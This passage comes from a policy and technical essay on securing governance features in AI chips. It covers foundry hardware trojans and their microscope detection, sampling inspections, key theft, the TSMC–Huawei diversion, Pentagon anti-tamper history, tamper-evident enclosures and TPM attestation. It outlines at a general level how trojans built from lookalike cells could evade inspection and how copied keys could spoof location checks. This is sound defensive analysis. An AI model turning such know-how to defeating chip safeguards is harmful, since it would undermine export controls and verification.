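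The Pentagon has had to accept a similar risk. The National Academies concluded that as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, the military can have trusted chips or the most advanced chips, but no chip that is both. They want the Pentagon to work with commercial foundries and give up some of its traditional controls.

Foreign factories already supply some of the chips in the US military's best weapons. The F-35 fighter reportedly uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) that the American company Xilinx designed and Taiwan's TSMC made. An FPGA leaves the factory without a fixed function, and the customer later loads a file that configures its circuits. The foundry never needs to see that file, so a saboteur there would have to guess what the chip will do.

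An AI chip built this way would be far too slow, but a small security processor beside the AI chip might not be. Petrie and Aarne (2025) list FPGAs as one option in *Part II*, the technical volume of the proposal for such a processor, and add that an FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect.

### Where leading AI chips are made

In 2022 the United States had no capacity to make chips below 10 nanometers, according to the National Academies. TSMC has since opened a plant in Phoenix, Arizona, and in October 2025 NVIDIA presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. As of 2026, most leading AI chips still come from Taiwan. Blackwell's successors need TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which the company planned to bring to Arizona in 2027.

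Packaging is even more concentrated. TSMC joins most of the dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) to their memory in Taiwan. When TSMC's Phoenix plant began making Blackwell wafers, it had to send them to Taiwan by air for packaging. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant near Phoenix, but planned to start production only in 2028. Taiwanese contractors also do much of the final testing.

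A wafer plant in the United States puts the printing of the circuits under closer American supervision, but if the chip receives or registers its key at final test, that step could still happen in Taiwan.

Some chips stop in the United States on their way to customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department made independent testing there a condition for selling chips like the H200 to China. A testing laboratory would be a convenient place to set samples aside for inspection or to register keys.

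During production, someone could weaken the governance feature, copy the keys, or take chips out of the factory without a record.

### Sabotage at the foundry

A saboteur could change the circuits that generate a secret key or check a license. Whoever planned to break the rules would benefit, so under export controls the obvious suspect is China, acting through an insider. TSMC itself would gain little and could lose its customers if the change were discovered.

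Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the design files, acting alone, could make a small substitution, which the factory would then reproduce in the normal way. Someone who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry could do the same. Either attacker would have to find the right place in a layout with billions of transistors, and the altered chip would have to pass the designer's tests.

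The cheapest precautions are procedural: the designer can sign the files so that any later change is detectable, restrict access to them, and log every edit. Electrical testing also helps, but a trojan that stays dormant until it receives a rare signal may go undetected. Looking for the change directly requires opening finished chips.

### Searching for trojans with a microscope

The best public evidence on how well this works comes from a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The experiment used four chips made on progressively smaller processes, from 90 to 28 nanometers. Together the chips contained about 3.4 million cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job.

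One team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file but did not change the chips. For the other team, this was the same as a foundry changing the design in ten places. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer of circuits with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the altered file.

| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time | Computing time |
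|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. It also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, a tiny share, but somebody has to look at each one. Dust and debris caused 161 of them, and innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that a clean room would improve the results.

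The main die of a leading AI chip can measure about 800 square millimeters. At the speed of the 28-nanometer test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph it. At the test's rate of false alarms per square millimeter, the inspection would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because a 4-nanometer process fits more and smaller cells into each square millimeter.

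Microscope time depends partly on budget, since several machines can share the work, and heavily on the settings. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from two minutes to almost 31 days for one chip 1.5 millimeters square.

A more basic problem is that some cells with different functions look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the 2023 images with a better method and found every change. But on all four chips they also found pairs of such cells that were indistinguishable, or nearly so, in the images. Using only these pairs, they designed a backdoor for an open-source processor that this kind of inspection would miss. They expect more lookalikes in chips made with smaller processes, and doubt that sharper images alone would solve the problem.

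The designer can avoid using the lookalike cells, so that if a saboteur swaps one in, it looks different from the cell that should be there. On the 28-nanometer process, the designer would have to give up nine types of cell to remove the worst pairs, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have a negligible effect on chip area and speed. They did not study sabotage that changes the silicon's chemistry but not its visible shape, which takes more expensive imaging to detect.

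On an AI chip, it makes sense to use this method on the governance feature rather than the whole die. Based on the 28-nanometer results, photographing a block of one square millimeter would probably take a day or two, and longer on a newer process. A change elsewhere on the die could still bypass the feature, so the designer should keep the feature's connections to the rest of the chip few and easy to inspect.

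### How many chips to open

This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so a verifier can only check a sample. Suppose a saboteur has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, and an inspector opens *k* of them at random. The inspector finds no altered chip only if all *k* are clean, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If *f* is 1%, then 300 samples give about a 95% chance. The size of the production run hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The 300 chips would be worth $9 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each, compared with $3 billion for a run of 100,000.

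The formula assumes that the inspector always recognizes an altered chip. Puschner and colleagues found only 70% of the changes at 28 nanometers. If the inspector has the same chance of recognizing an altered chip, 300 samples give an 88% chance of detection, and it takes about 430 to get back to 95%. If the alteration is invisible, taking more samples will not help.

The formula also shows why some kinds of sabotage are much riskier for the saboteur than others. A foundry normally prints a whole production run from the same set of masks. The National Academies put the largest area that an advanced mask can print at under 900 square millimeters, which leaves room for only one 800-square-millimeter die. Every chip printed from an altered mask therefore has the same alteration, so *f* is 100%, and opening a single chip is enough to find the change if it is visible. The foundry could make a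 second set of masks for some of the wafers, but that would cost millions of dollars and involve more people.

If a separate security processor measured 10 square millimeters, a mask could hold about 80 copies of it, and a saboteur might alter just one. An inspector could respond by opening one chip from each of the 80 positions on the mask.

Swapping individual chips after production is harder to catch. If someone replaced 20 chips in a shipment of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have only about a 6% chance of including one. Twenty bad chips could be disastrous in weapons but matter less for export controls. Swapping thousands in one shipment would raise the fraction of swapped chips enough for sampling to detect.

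### Copied keys

Copying keys would be especially useful to a smuggler. With a copy of a chip's key, a smuggler could use the chip in Shenzhen while an ordinary computer in Singapore, where the chip was supposed to be, answered its location checks. Stealing the key would require access to the machines that load keys or to a database that stores them. Getting that access is probably easier than altering a chip's circuits, and a stolen database could expose every key at once.

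RSA, an American company, made small electronic tokens that generated login codes, and it kept copies of the tokens' secret keys. In March 2011, hackers broke into RSA and stole information about those keys. RSA later confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, the defense contractor that makes the F-35, and offered to replace customers' tokens.

The best way to protect a chip's secret key is to ensure that no copy of it exists. The chip can generate the key from random electrical noise and release only the matching public key. Petrie and Aarne describe another option, a physically unclonable function, in which the chip derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences that make its hardware unique. Both methods depend on the circuits that produce the key, so an inspector should photograph those circuits among the first.

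Someone still has to register the public number, and a dishonest test contractor could register one that came from an ordinary computer. The verifier's list would then include a chip that did not exist. To prevent this, NVIDIA could install its own sealed machine at the test site to sign one certificate for each chip that passed. NVIDIA would control the machine remotely and compare the number of certificates with the number of chips tested. The contractor would do the physical work but could not approve a public number on its own.

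NVIDIA does not seem to have published enough about how it puts keys on its chips for an outsider to judge who could copy the keys.

### Chips that leave without a record

A dishonest employee could also report good chips as defective and sell them, or a factory could run extra wafers at night. The likely buyer would be a company that could not buy the chips legally. It could do little with bare dies without memory and advanced packaging, so the thieves would need help at the packaging plant or access to another one.

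Counting wafers makes extra production harder to hide, but insiders could still report good dies as scrap and sell them. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of this size, so 10,000 wafers would hold about 600,000 dies, many of them defective. If insiders falsely reported 2% of all the dies as scrap, they would have 12,000 to sell. The verifier therefore needs a test result for every position on every wafer, and a witness when the factory destroys the scrap. Packaging plants can also compare the number of memory stacks they receive with the number of finished chips.

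The harm an unrecorded chip does depends on the governance feature. Location verification is useless against it, because nobody knows to check its location. A usage limit is more effective, since a chip with no registered key could not obtain a license.

Putting the feature on the main die also helps. Petrie and Aarne note that the feature is then on the same mask as the rest of the chip, so it is harder to divert chips without it than when a separate security processor is attached later. They also describe fitting the processor to existing hardware, which would be quicker to deploy but need more supply chain security.

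### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

In the largest known failure at a foundry, TSMC openly made chips for a customer that was apparently acting for someone else. The failure involved none of the problems described above.

Since 2020 TSMC has needed an American license to supply Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made the die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied direct business links with Huawei.

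By that time Huawei had a large stock. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose government sources said that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) reports that analysts have put the number of matching chips at almost three million.

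An inspection for trojans would have found nothing wrong with these dies, because TSMC apparently made exactly what the customer ordered. Every wafer could also have been recorded. A requirement that American designers include a governance feature would not have applied to these dies, because Huawei designed them.

A foundry can prevent this only by checking who its customer is and what the design is. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910, which Sophgo's chip closely resembled, so it might have noticed the resemblance if it had compared Sophgo's design with its own archive.

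American rules now put more of this work on foundries, which must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule of November 19, 2026 left foundries and packaging companies with fewer ways to rebut that presumption. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says they can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications. TSMC's reported pause threatens the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars, so it will also hurt innocent customers.

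A government could use the same checkpoint to enforce governance features by forbidding foundries to make any large AI chip that lacks an approved feature. This would affect designers outside the United States who need TSMC to make their chips. But the foundry would have to understand its customers' layouts well enough to recognize the feature, and an insider could use that knowledge to sabotage the feature.

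### A rival state that distrusts the designer

So far the verifier has been able to rely on NVIDIA, which China could not do. China could buy many chips, open them and find any that differed from the rest, but this would not reveal a backdoor in the original design, because every chip would have it.

Nuclear arms control offers some useful procedures. From 2007, British and Norwegian experts worked on ways to verify that a state had dismantled a warhead. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain played the inspector. The two countries also designed a radiation detector that gave a yes-or-no result with a green and a red light.

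With joint design, neither side has to accept the other's equipment unseen, but either could still tamper with the finished device. To guard against this, the host provides several identical devices, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the warhead and which to take home and dismantle. They cannot take home the one they used, because it may have recorded secrets. Since the host does not know which device will go where, it cannot rig only the one that takes the measurement.

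Kütt and Glaser's prototype relied instead on a simple, old processor.

Random selection would transfer best to AI chips. Two states could let each other choose chips from the production line, after the keys were registered but before anyone knew which chips would go to which data center. Joint design is realistic only for a small part, such as the separate security processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Each state could then do the comparison without relying on the other's laboratory.

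Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting each AI chip with processors from different manufacturers. Three processors could run the same instructions and the chip could use the majority result, so a backdoor in one processor would not decide the outcome. China and the United States could each have one made domestically, but they would have to agree on a source for the third. Petrie and Aarne warn that this design may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the use of the chip.

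Keeping the processor simple is harder, because a simpler processor can check less. A processor made on a 28-nanometer or older process could verify licenses and sign reports, and inspectors could photograph it with existing methods. Petrie and Aarne would also like the processor to be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. That would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power, and probably a newer process, which would make the processor harder to inspect. Two states that badly distrusted each other might do better to accept cruder checks from a processor that both could examine.

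### Chips designed and made in China

An American mandate can apply to chips that NVIDIA designs and, through TSMC, to many that others design, but not to chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese foundry makes.

These chips are a growing part of China's supply. Epoch AI says many of the dies in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. It expects the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on Chinese manufacturing. Huawei also shrank each main die from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

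SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, although phones and other products also need some of that capacity.

Export controls on chipmaking equipment can slow this growth, but they cannot add a governance feature to the chips. Only Beijing could require one, and it would probably do so at other governments' request only as part of an agreement. American inspectors would then have to ask SMIC for wafer counts, random samples and access to the key provisioning room. The United States would have to decide how much of the same access to offer at TSMC's Arizona plant.

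## The Pentagon's anti-tamper program for exported weapons

Secure manufacturing and design do not help much once a chip belongs to someone who wants to take it apart. The Pentagon has this problem with weapons it sells abroad or loses in combat, and since 1999 its policy has been to build protection into them. The stated aim is to delay attackers. In two of the few cases with public figures, protection added about 10% to costs. Programs that started work on protection late had the most trouble. There is almost no public evidence of how long the protection lasts against a capable state.

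### From a memo to a directive

In a memo of February 4, 1999, the Pentagon's head of acquisition told the armed services to use anti-tamper techniques in their weapons. A memo of January 5, 2001 made the Air Force the executive agent, which runs the policy for the whole department. The executive agent's office at first had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

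Memos proved to be a weak way to set anti-tamper policy. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up audit, reported one service's anti-tamper officer as saying that program managers might disregard the memos because they were so broad. The Department of Defense replaced them with a formal directive in September 2015, more than 16 years after the policy began. It last amended the directive in December 2020, and that version was still in force in 2026, according to *DoW Directives*, the official list published under the department's new name, the Department of War.

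The program's aim has always been modest. In 2004 GAO wrote that anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and are meant to "delay or discourage" it. The 2015 directive defines anti-tamper slightly more ambitiously, as work to "prevent or delay" exploitation. It is safer to assume that the techniques won't prevent exploitation, because whoever captures a missile can study it for as long as they like.

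Delay can still be very useful. Suppose a rival would need three years to study a captured radar and build a jammer against it, but anti-tamper protection extends that to eight. If the United States replaces the radar after six years, the jammer arrives too late.

### How a weapons program chooses its protection

If the United States planned to export a radar-guided missile, the program manager would first have to decide which of its technologies were critical. The Pentagon's handbook counted a technology as critical if compromising it would reduce combat effectiveness, shorten the weapon's expected combat life or significantly change the program's direction. The software that picks out a target from radar clutter would probably qualify, but the fins probably wouldn't.

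The manager then asks intelligence agencies who might get hold of the missile and how good those parties are at reverse engineering. Under the directive, this assessment covers how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system will be. A missile stored at dozens of foreign air bases is more exposed than a satellite.

The weapons program next chooses its anti-tamper techniques, and GAO gives two unclassified examples. Software encryption scrambles instructions so that they are unintelligible until the device deciphers them. A thin opaque coating makes a component hard to remove or dissect without badly damaging it. A program can use both on the same chip, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the other.

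A separate team, with members from several parts of the Pentagon, then verifies that the protection works. The 2015 directive requires this evaluation to be independent of the program. NSA also checks that the encryption is about as strong as the physical protection, since strong physical protection is of little use if the encryption is weak.

Finally, the manager writes an anti-tamper plan, which is part of the program protection plan, the weapon's overall security document. The anti-tamper plan lists the critical items and the level of protection for each, and describes the techniques, their evaluation, and how the program will manage any keys.

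Before the missile is exported, the Air Force and the Pentagon's policy office must also confirm that it meets its anti-tamper requirements. DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, a change to the arms-sales manual, tells officials to consult the Air Force's anti-tamper office before they propose the transfer to the buyer.

### What it cost

The best public figures come from the 2004 audit. GAO collected information from 17 weapons programs, 12 of which reported critical technologies, and studied six in depth. It did not name them. The table gives the five cases with the clearest effects on cost or schedule.

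| Program | Cost of anti-tamper | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade with a protected receiver | Total unit cost up an estimated $31 million, or 10% | None reported |
| A program without enough money for protection | A budget increase of $56 million, or 10% | Waiting for the money before starting |
| A program that changed its contract | $12.5 million, plus a possible $3,372 per unit in later production | Contributed to a six-month delay |
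| A program with two critical technologies | An estimated $87 million, about half of it for testing | Perhaps five years to apply the techniques adequately |
| An international program | Contractor still preparing an estimate | 60 days so far |

The contractor first estimated $35 million, and the program office brought the figure down to $12.5 million by rejecting some of the proposed techniques. The program with the $87 million estimate would spend the money only if the government approved the weapon for export.

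Several of the programs with large cost increases or delays had started anti-tamper work late, during development or afterwards. In one program, the people applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the engineers working on the rest of the system, and nobody discovered that the coating caused malfunctions until just before production. Another program tried a generic coating, which also made the system malfunction. The program then asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked.

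A third program needed a technique for miniature parts that was due in 2002 but had been delayed to 2006. In the meantime, American troops were to guard the device whenever it was abroad and keep it in a locked room.

### Who decides what is critical

Managers also disagreed about what needed protection. One listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another listed the whole system as a single critical technology, which the agency broke down into about 15. Two managers said their systems had none, until a senior committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told them to reconsider.

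I suspect incentives explain some of this, as well as expertise. Most programs had no separate budget for anti-tamper, so a manager who found something critical had to pay to protect it with money meant for delivering the weapon on time.

The same technology could also be protected in one weapon and exposed in another. An intelligence official told GAO that two services had used the same critical technology, but only one had protected it. Anyone who captured the unprotected system could have learned how both worked. The services eventually protected both systems.

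### What is known since

These figures come from fieldwork GAO did in 2003 with a small sample, and both the weapons and the techniques have changed since. Newer public cost figures for individual programs do not seem to exist.

The 2008 audit found that the Pentagon had taken some useful steps, such as creating an online course and a searchable list of critical technologies, but that all of GAO's 2004 recommendations remained open. Programs received threat assessments that contradicted each other, typically about foreign countries' skill at reverse engineering. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that wrote some of these assessments stopped completing them for about six months in 2006. Four of five programs that had reached the stage of choosing anti-tamper techniques had trouble deciding how much protection was enough.

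GAO later closed both of its 2008 recommendations as implemented, after the Pentagon issued guidelines and created a two-day course. GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) found that training had improved and that a separate Pentagon initiative had moved anti-tamper features much earlier, into the design phase.

The central office's spending has also grown. *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2009), an Air Force budget exhibit, lists $12.4 million for fiscal 2008. A later exhibit with the same title lists $25.9 million for 2016. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) shows $65.4 million for 2025 and a request for $130.6 million for 2027, which is about 16 times the 2004 budget without adjusting for inflation. These figures exclude what weapons programs themselves spend on protection.

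None of this shows whether the protection works. In 2008, GAO did not assess whether programs had protected their systems well enough. In a web page archived in 2020, *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, GAO still wanted the anti-tamper program to establish measures of its effectiveness. The Pentagon may have good classified evidence from its own laboratories, but an AI regulator that hasn't seen that evidence can't rely on it.

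### Two aircraft in foreign hands

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3, which was full of equipment for intercepting signals, made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and returned the aircraft in pieces after three months.

The crew tried to destroy the secret material on board, partly with an axe, but did not finish. Navy investigators judged it highly probable that China had obtained classified material that survived. How much China learned is less clear. Relying largely on unnamed sources, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* in 2010 that China had reverse engineered the plane's operating system and used it to read American naval communications. No public document seems to confirm this.

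The second aircraft, an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone, had no crew on board to destroy anything. Iran displayed it in December 2011, and it looked largely intact. President Obama said that the United States had asked for it back, but Iran kept it.

Most of the rest of the story consists of claims by the governments involved. Iran said its forces had taken control of the RQ-170 electronically and landed it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later released video that it said came from the drone's memory, and in 2014 it unveiled what it called a copy. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and Israeli officers said its design was based on the RQ-170. Iran may well have copied the shape, but that is weak evidence that it copied the electronics, because anyone who has the aircraft can measure its shape.

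Both losses show what anti-tamper protection has to withstand. The new holder has months or years to study the equipment, a state's laboratories, and no reason to announce what it learns. The EP-3 loss also shows the weakness of any protection that depends on people acting correctly in an emergency. If the holder of an exported AI chip is the adversary, nobody on site would even try to protect it. Neither loss is a fair test of the anti-tamper program, though, because the policy was only two years old when the EP-3 landed with older equipment aboard, and the government has not said what protection the RQ-170 carried.

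### Deciding early what to protect on an AI chip

A governance feature needs far less protection than a whole AI chip. The critical items are probably the secret key, the code that checks firmware signatures, the circuits that enforce any limit, and the connections between these and the rest of the chip. NVIDIA has commercial reasons to hide the rest of the design, but a verifier doesn't need it hidden. Writing a short list of critical items before layout starts would avoid the argument over 400 technologies.

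NVIDIA should not write the list alone because, like the Pentagon's program managers, it would be paying for protection that mainly benefits somebody else. The Commerce Department, or whoever the verifier is, should approve the list. It should also give every chip designer the same description of the attacker, so that companies do not have to reconcile conflicting threat assessments as the weapons programs did.

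The list should also cover other products that use the same security circuits. If NVIDIA put those circuits in a cheap graphics card without the protection, an attacker could study them there, much as an enemy could have learned about one military service's weapon by studying another's.

Adding security features late would hurt AI chips even more than weapons. One weapons program expected to take five years to apply anti-tamper techniques, which is longer than the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for a chip. Even six months is a large part of the time between NVIDIA's product generations. The company sold about $51 billion of data-center products in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so delaying a new generation could easily cost more than all the anti-tamper work in GAO's report.

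The engineering would be cheap per chip. The $87 million estimate comes to $870 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips, or $87 if spread over a million. The recurring cost matters more, because the $3,372 per unit in GAO's report is roughly $6,000 in today's money, a fifth of the price of a $30,000 chip. That figure is for low-volume military work, so mass production should lower it, but nobody has yet manufactured strong protection for AI chips at scale.

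When anti-tamper protection was not ready, the Pentagon used guards and a locked room instead. The equivalent for AI chips is to keep them in a data center run by a trusted company and rent out access instead of selling the hardware. This gives up some sales, and the operator still has to monitor its customers, but it does not depend on an unproven enclosure.

### Planning for defeat

If anti-tamper protection only delays an attacker, a verifier should decide in advance what to do once that delay is over. One precaution is to give every chip its own key, so that breaking one chip does not unlock the others. Another is to rely on a chip's reports alone for a limited period, say its first three years, and after that ask for other evidence, such as a site visit.

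The date should not depend on news of a successful attack, because a company that had learned to unlock its chips would keep quiet, just as China did not publish its findings from the EP-3. Regular attack tests by the verifier's own laboratory would give some warning. If the laboratory breaks a chip in six months with a modest budget, the verifier should assume that a state can too.

Old chips can still be dangerous after trust in them expires. A large number of three-year-old chips can train a capable model, just less efficiently. Anti-tamper protection therefore has to delay attackers until a chip is no longer worth unlocking, which may be after its first owner replaces it.

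### Enclosures for AI chips

The most ambitious proposals put the AI chip inside a protective enclosure. The enclosure proposed by Petrie and colleagues would also hold the separate processor that checks the chip's traffic.

Banks already use small enclosures of this kind in hardware security modules, which are sealed computers that store cryptographic keys, for example to check the PINs of bank cards. In a typical high-security model, a fine mesh of conductors surrounds the circuit board, and a battery-powered sensor monitors the mesh even when the module is switched off. If something breaks or disturbs the mesh, the module erases its keys. FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, requires an envelope that completely covers the module at its top security level.

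Erasing the keys is enough to protect a bank's device, because the keys are what a thief wants. Someone who opens an AI chip's enclosure wants the computing power, so the chip must also be unable to compute without its key. Otherwise, a smuggler could keep using the chip after the key was erased. This makes the enclosure's response more drastic than the bank's, and a false alarm more expensive because it disables the chip.

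Cooling is the most obvious physical obstacle. A security module gives off perhaps a few tens of watts, while a Blackwell GPU can give off 1,000 or more, and mesh and resin hold heat in. Engineers could make the metal plate that cools the chip part of the enclosure's wall, or run coolant pipes through the wall, but the sensors would then have to cover the joints. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, have tried an approach that lets air flow freely. They filled a server case with radio waves and detected intrusions, even by a thin needle, from changes in the reflections. The laboratory result is promising, but data centers are noisier than laboratories.

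A larger enclosure can need fewer openings for cables, but it makes repair harder. One of NVIDIA's large Blackwell systems connects 72 GPUs in a rack with thousands of copper cables. An enclosure around each GPU would need openings for these very fast links. An enclosure around the whole rack would need far fewer openings, but technicians would have to get inside it to make repairs.

When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. That is about one a month for every 72 chips. If a quarter of these interruptions required opening the rack, a 72-chip rack would be opened about three times a year. The holder's own technicians could not do this unsupervised, and sending inspectors to every repair would be very expensive. A better plan might be to seal smaller units, replace a whole unit when something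 fails, and repair it at a depot the verifier trusts, though the holder would have to buy more spares.

O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. At Meta's rate of unexpected interruptions, the same cluster would already have about 47 a day, so three more would be tolerable if the chips could be restored. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the loss would be $30 million a year, or 1% of the cluster's value.

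Simultaneous alarms are a bigger danger, because a cooling failure or an earthquake could set off thousands of enclosures at once. It would therefore be sensible for an enclosure to stop the chip first and destroy its key only on strong evidence of an attack. This gives an attacker slightly more opportunity, but a regulator that accidentally destroyed a customer's data center would probably have to stop using the enclosures.

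### Secret protection and a treaty

The Pentagon keeps most of its anti-tamper techniques secret. Its database of techniques is classified, and so is the part of the protection plan that records a program's choices. There is a good argument for secrecy when the aim is delay, because an attacker who doesn't know what is inside has to work slowly and may ruin some samples while finding out.

The secrecy has caused problems even within the Pentagon. The Missile Defense Agency did not contribute to a Navy database of critical technologies because its information was too classified for the system. Some managers did not know about the anti-tamper handbook, partly because few copies were in circulation.

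Secrecy would also protect AI chips less than it protects weapons. An adversary might capture one missile, but could buy hundreds of AI chips and ruin many of them while studying them. Staff at the factories and packaging plants that apply the protection, many of which are in Taiwan, would also have to know how it works.

Secret anti-tamper techniques would be close to useless in a treaty with China. China would not install sealed American enclosures in its data centers without looking inside, for fear of a backdoor, and the United States would have the same objection to secret Chinese enclosures. If the United States let Chinese engineers examine its enclosures, it would reveal techniques that may also protect its missiles.

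Cryptographers have long preferred designs that do not need to be secret. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything except the key. Physical protection can come fairly close to meeting this standard. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Munich have built an envelope whose mesh is a physically unclonable function. The device gets its key from the mesh, so it can no longer reproduce the key if someone damages the mesh. Two states could both study the design, because the secret is different in every envelope and no one has to write it down.

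Nuclear inspectors used a simpler version for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard metal seal had random marks on the inside, which the agency recorded before use and checked against that record when the seal came back. A country could know how the seal worked and still be unable to make a matching one.

Publishing a design lets attackers practice on it, but it also lets many more people look for flaws before the parties rely on it. A treaty leaves the parties little choice but to disclose the design to each other. It is uncertain whether an enclosure that both sides have studied could resist attacks by either of them for three years. We can't tell from commercial experience, because bank security modules rarely face a state that has thousands of samples and wants the hardware inside.

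Each party could keep a little secrecy by adding its own passive seal to the outside of a jointly designed enclosure. A seal without electronics cannot transmit anything or switch off a chip, so the holder has less to fear from it. It would also give the other side an independent way to notice secret tampering.

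## Remote attestation in government computers

Physical protection can keep a chip's secret key safe. One of the main uses for such a key is remote attestation, in which a device signs a report about itself. Since 2007, the Pentagon has required new computers to include a security chip that can produce these reports. The chips were useful for encrypting disks and protecting logins, but as of late 2024 the Pentagon still did not require their use for attestation, partly because few vendors published what a healthy computer should report.

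NVIDIA has mostly solved that problem for its own AI chips. The more serious difference is that the Pentagon owns its computers and wants their reports to be true, while the holder of an AI chip may not want its reports to be true.

### The Trusted Platform Module

The security chip the Pentagon uses is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It generates and stores keys, signs data, and has registers that record what the computer loaded as it started. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, writes the specification. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard and others are part of the main processor. Neither kind can start, stop or scan anything by itself. *Trust and Trusted Computing Platforms* (Fisher, McCune and Andrews, 2011), a Pentagon-sponsored study, argues that this simplicity keeps the TPM cheap and makes it easier to trust.

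The Army moved first to require Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that TPMs would soon be mandatory in all Army computers, and that the Army had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops with them that March.

The rest of the Department of Defense followed in July 2007. The fourth paragraph of its memo *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices to include a TPM wherever one was available. An office that bought a computer without one had to justify it in writing. The department wanted the chips in place for security products that were still emerging.

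The Department of Defense's main cybersecurity instruction, *DoDI 8500.01* (2014), kept the requirement for a TPM in devices whose configuration guides call for one, and added device integrity checks to the reasons for it. It also directed NSA to work out how the department should use TPMs, seven years after the department had started requiring them. The department last amended the instruction in 2019, and the *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* from CSIAC, a Pentagon information center, lists no replacement up to August 2026.

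### Measuring each stage of startup

Attestation relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same number, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Engineers call the hash of a program its measurement.

When the computer powers on, a small piece of built-in firmware runs first. It measures the next program, sends the measurement to the TPM, and only then starts that program, which does the same for the one after it. If malicious software has replaced the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system), the TPM has a measurement of that software before it can do anything.

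The TPM combines each measurement with the value already in the register:

new = hash(old, measurement).

Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into the register. Until the computer restarts, it can only add another measurement.

In a toy version with three-digit numbers, the register starts at 0, and the "hash" is the last three digits of 7 × old value + measurement. The correct measurements are 412 for the firmware, 187 for the boot loader and 655 for the operating system. An attacker alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 930.

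| Stage | Correct measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 187 | 071 | 930 | 814 |
| Operating system | 655 | 152 | 655 | 353 |

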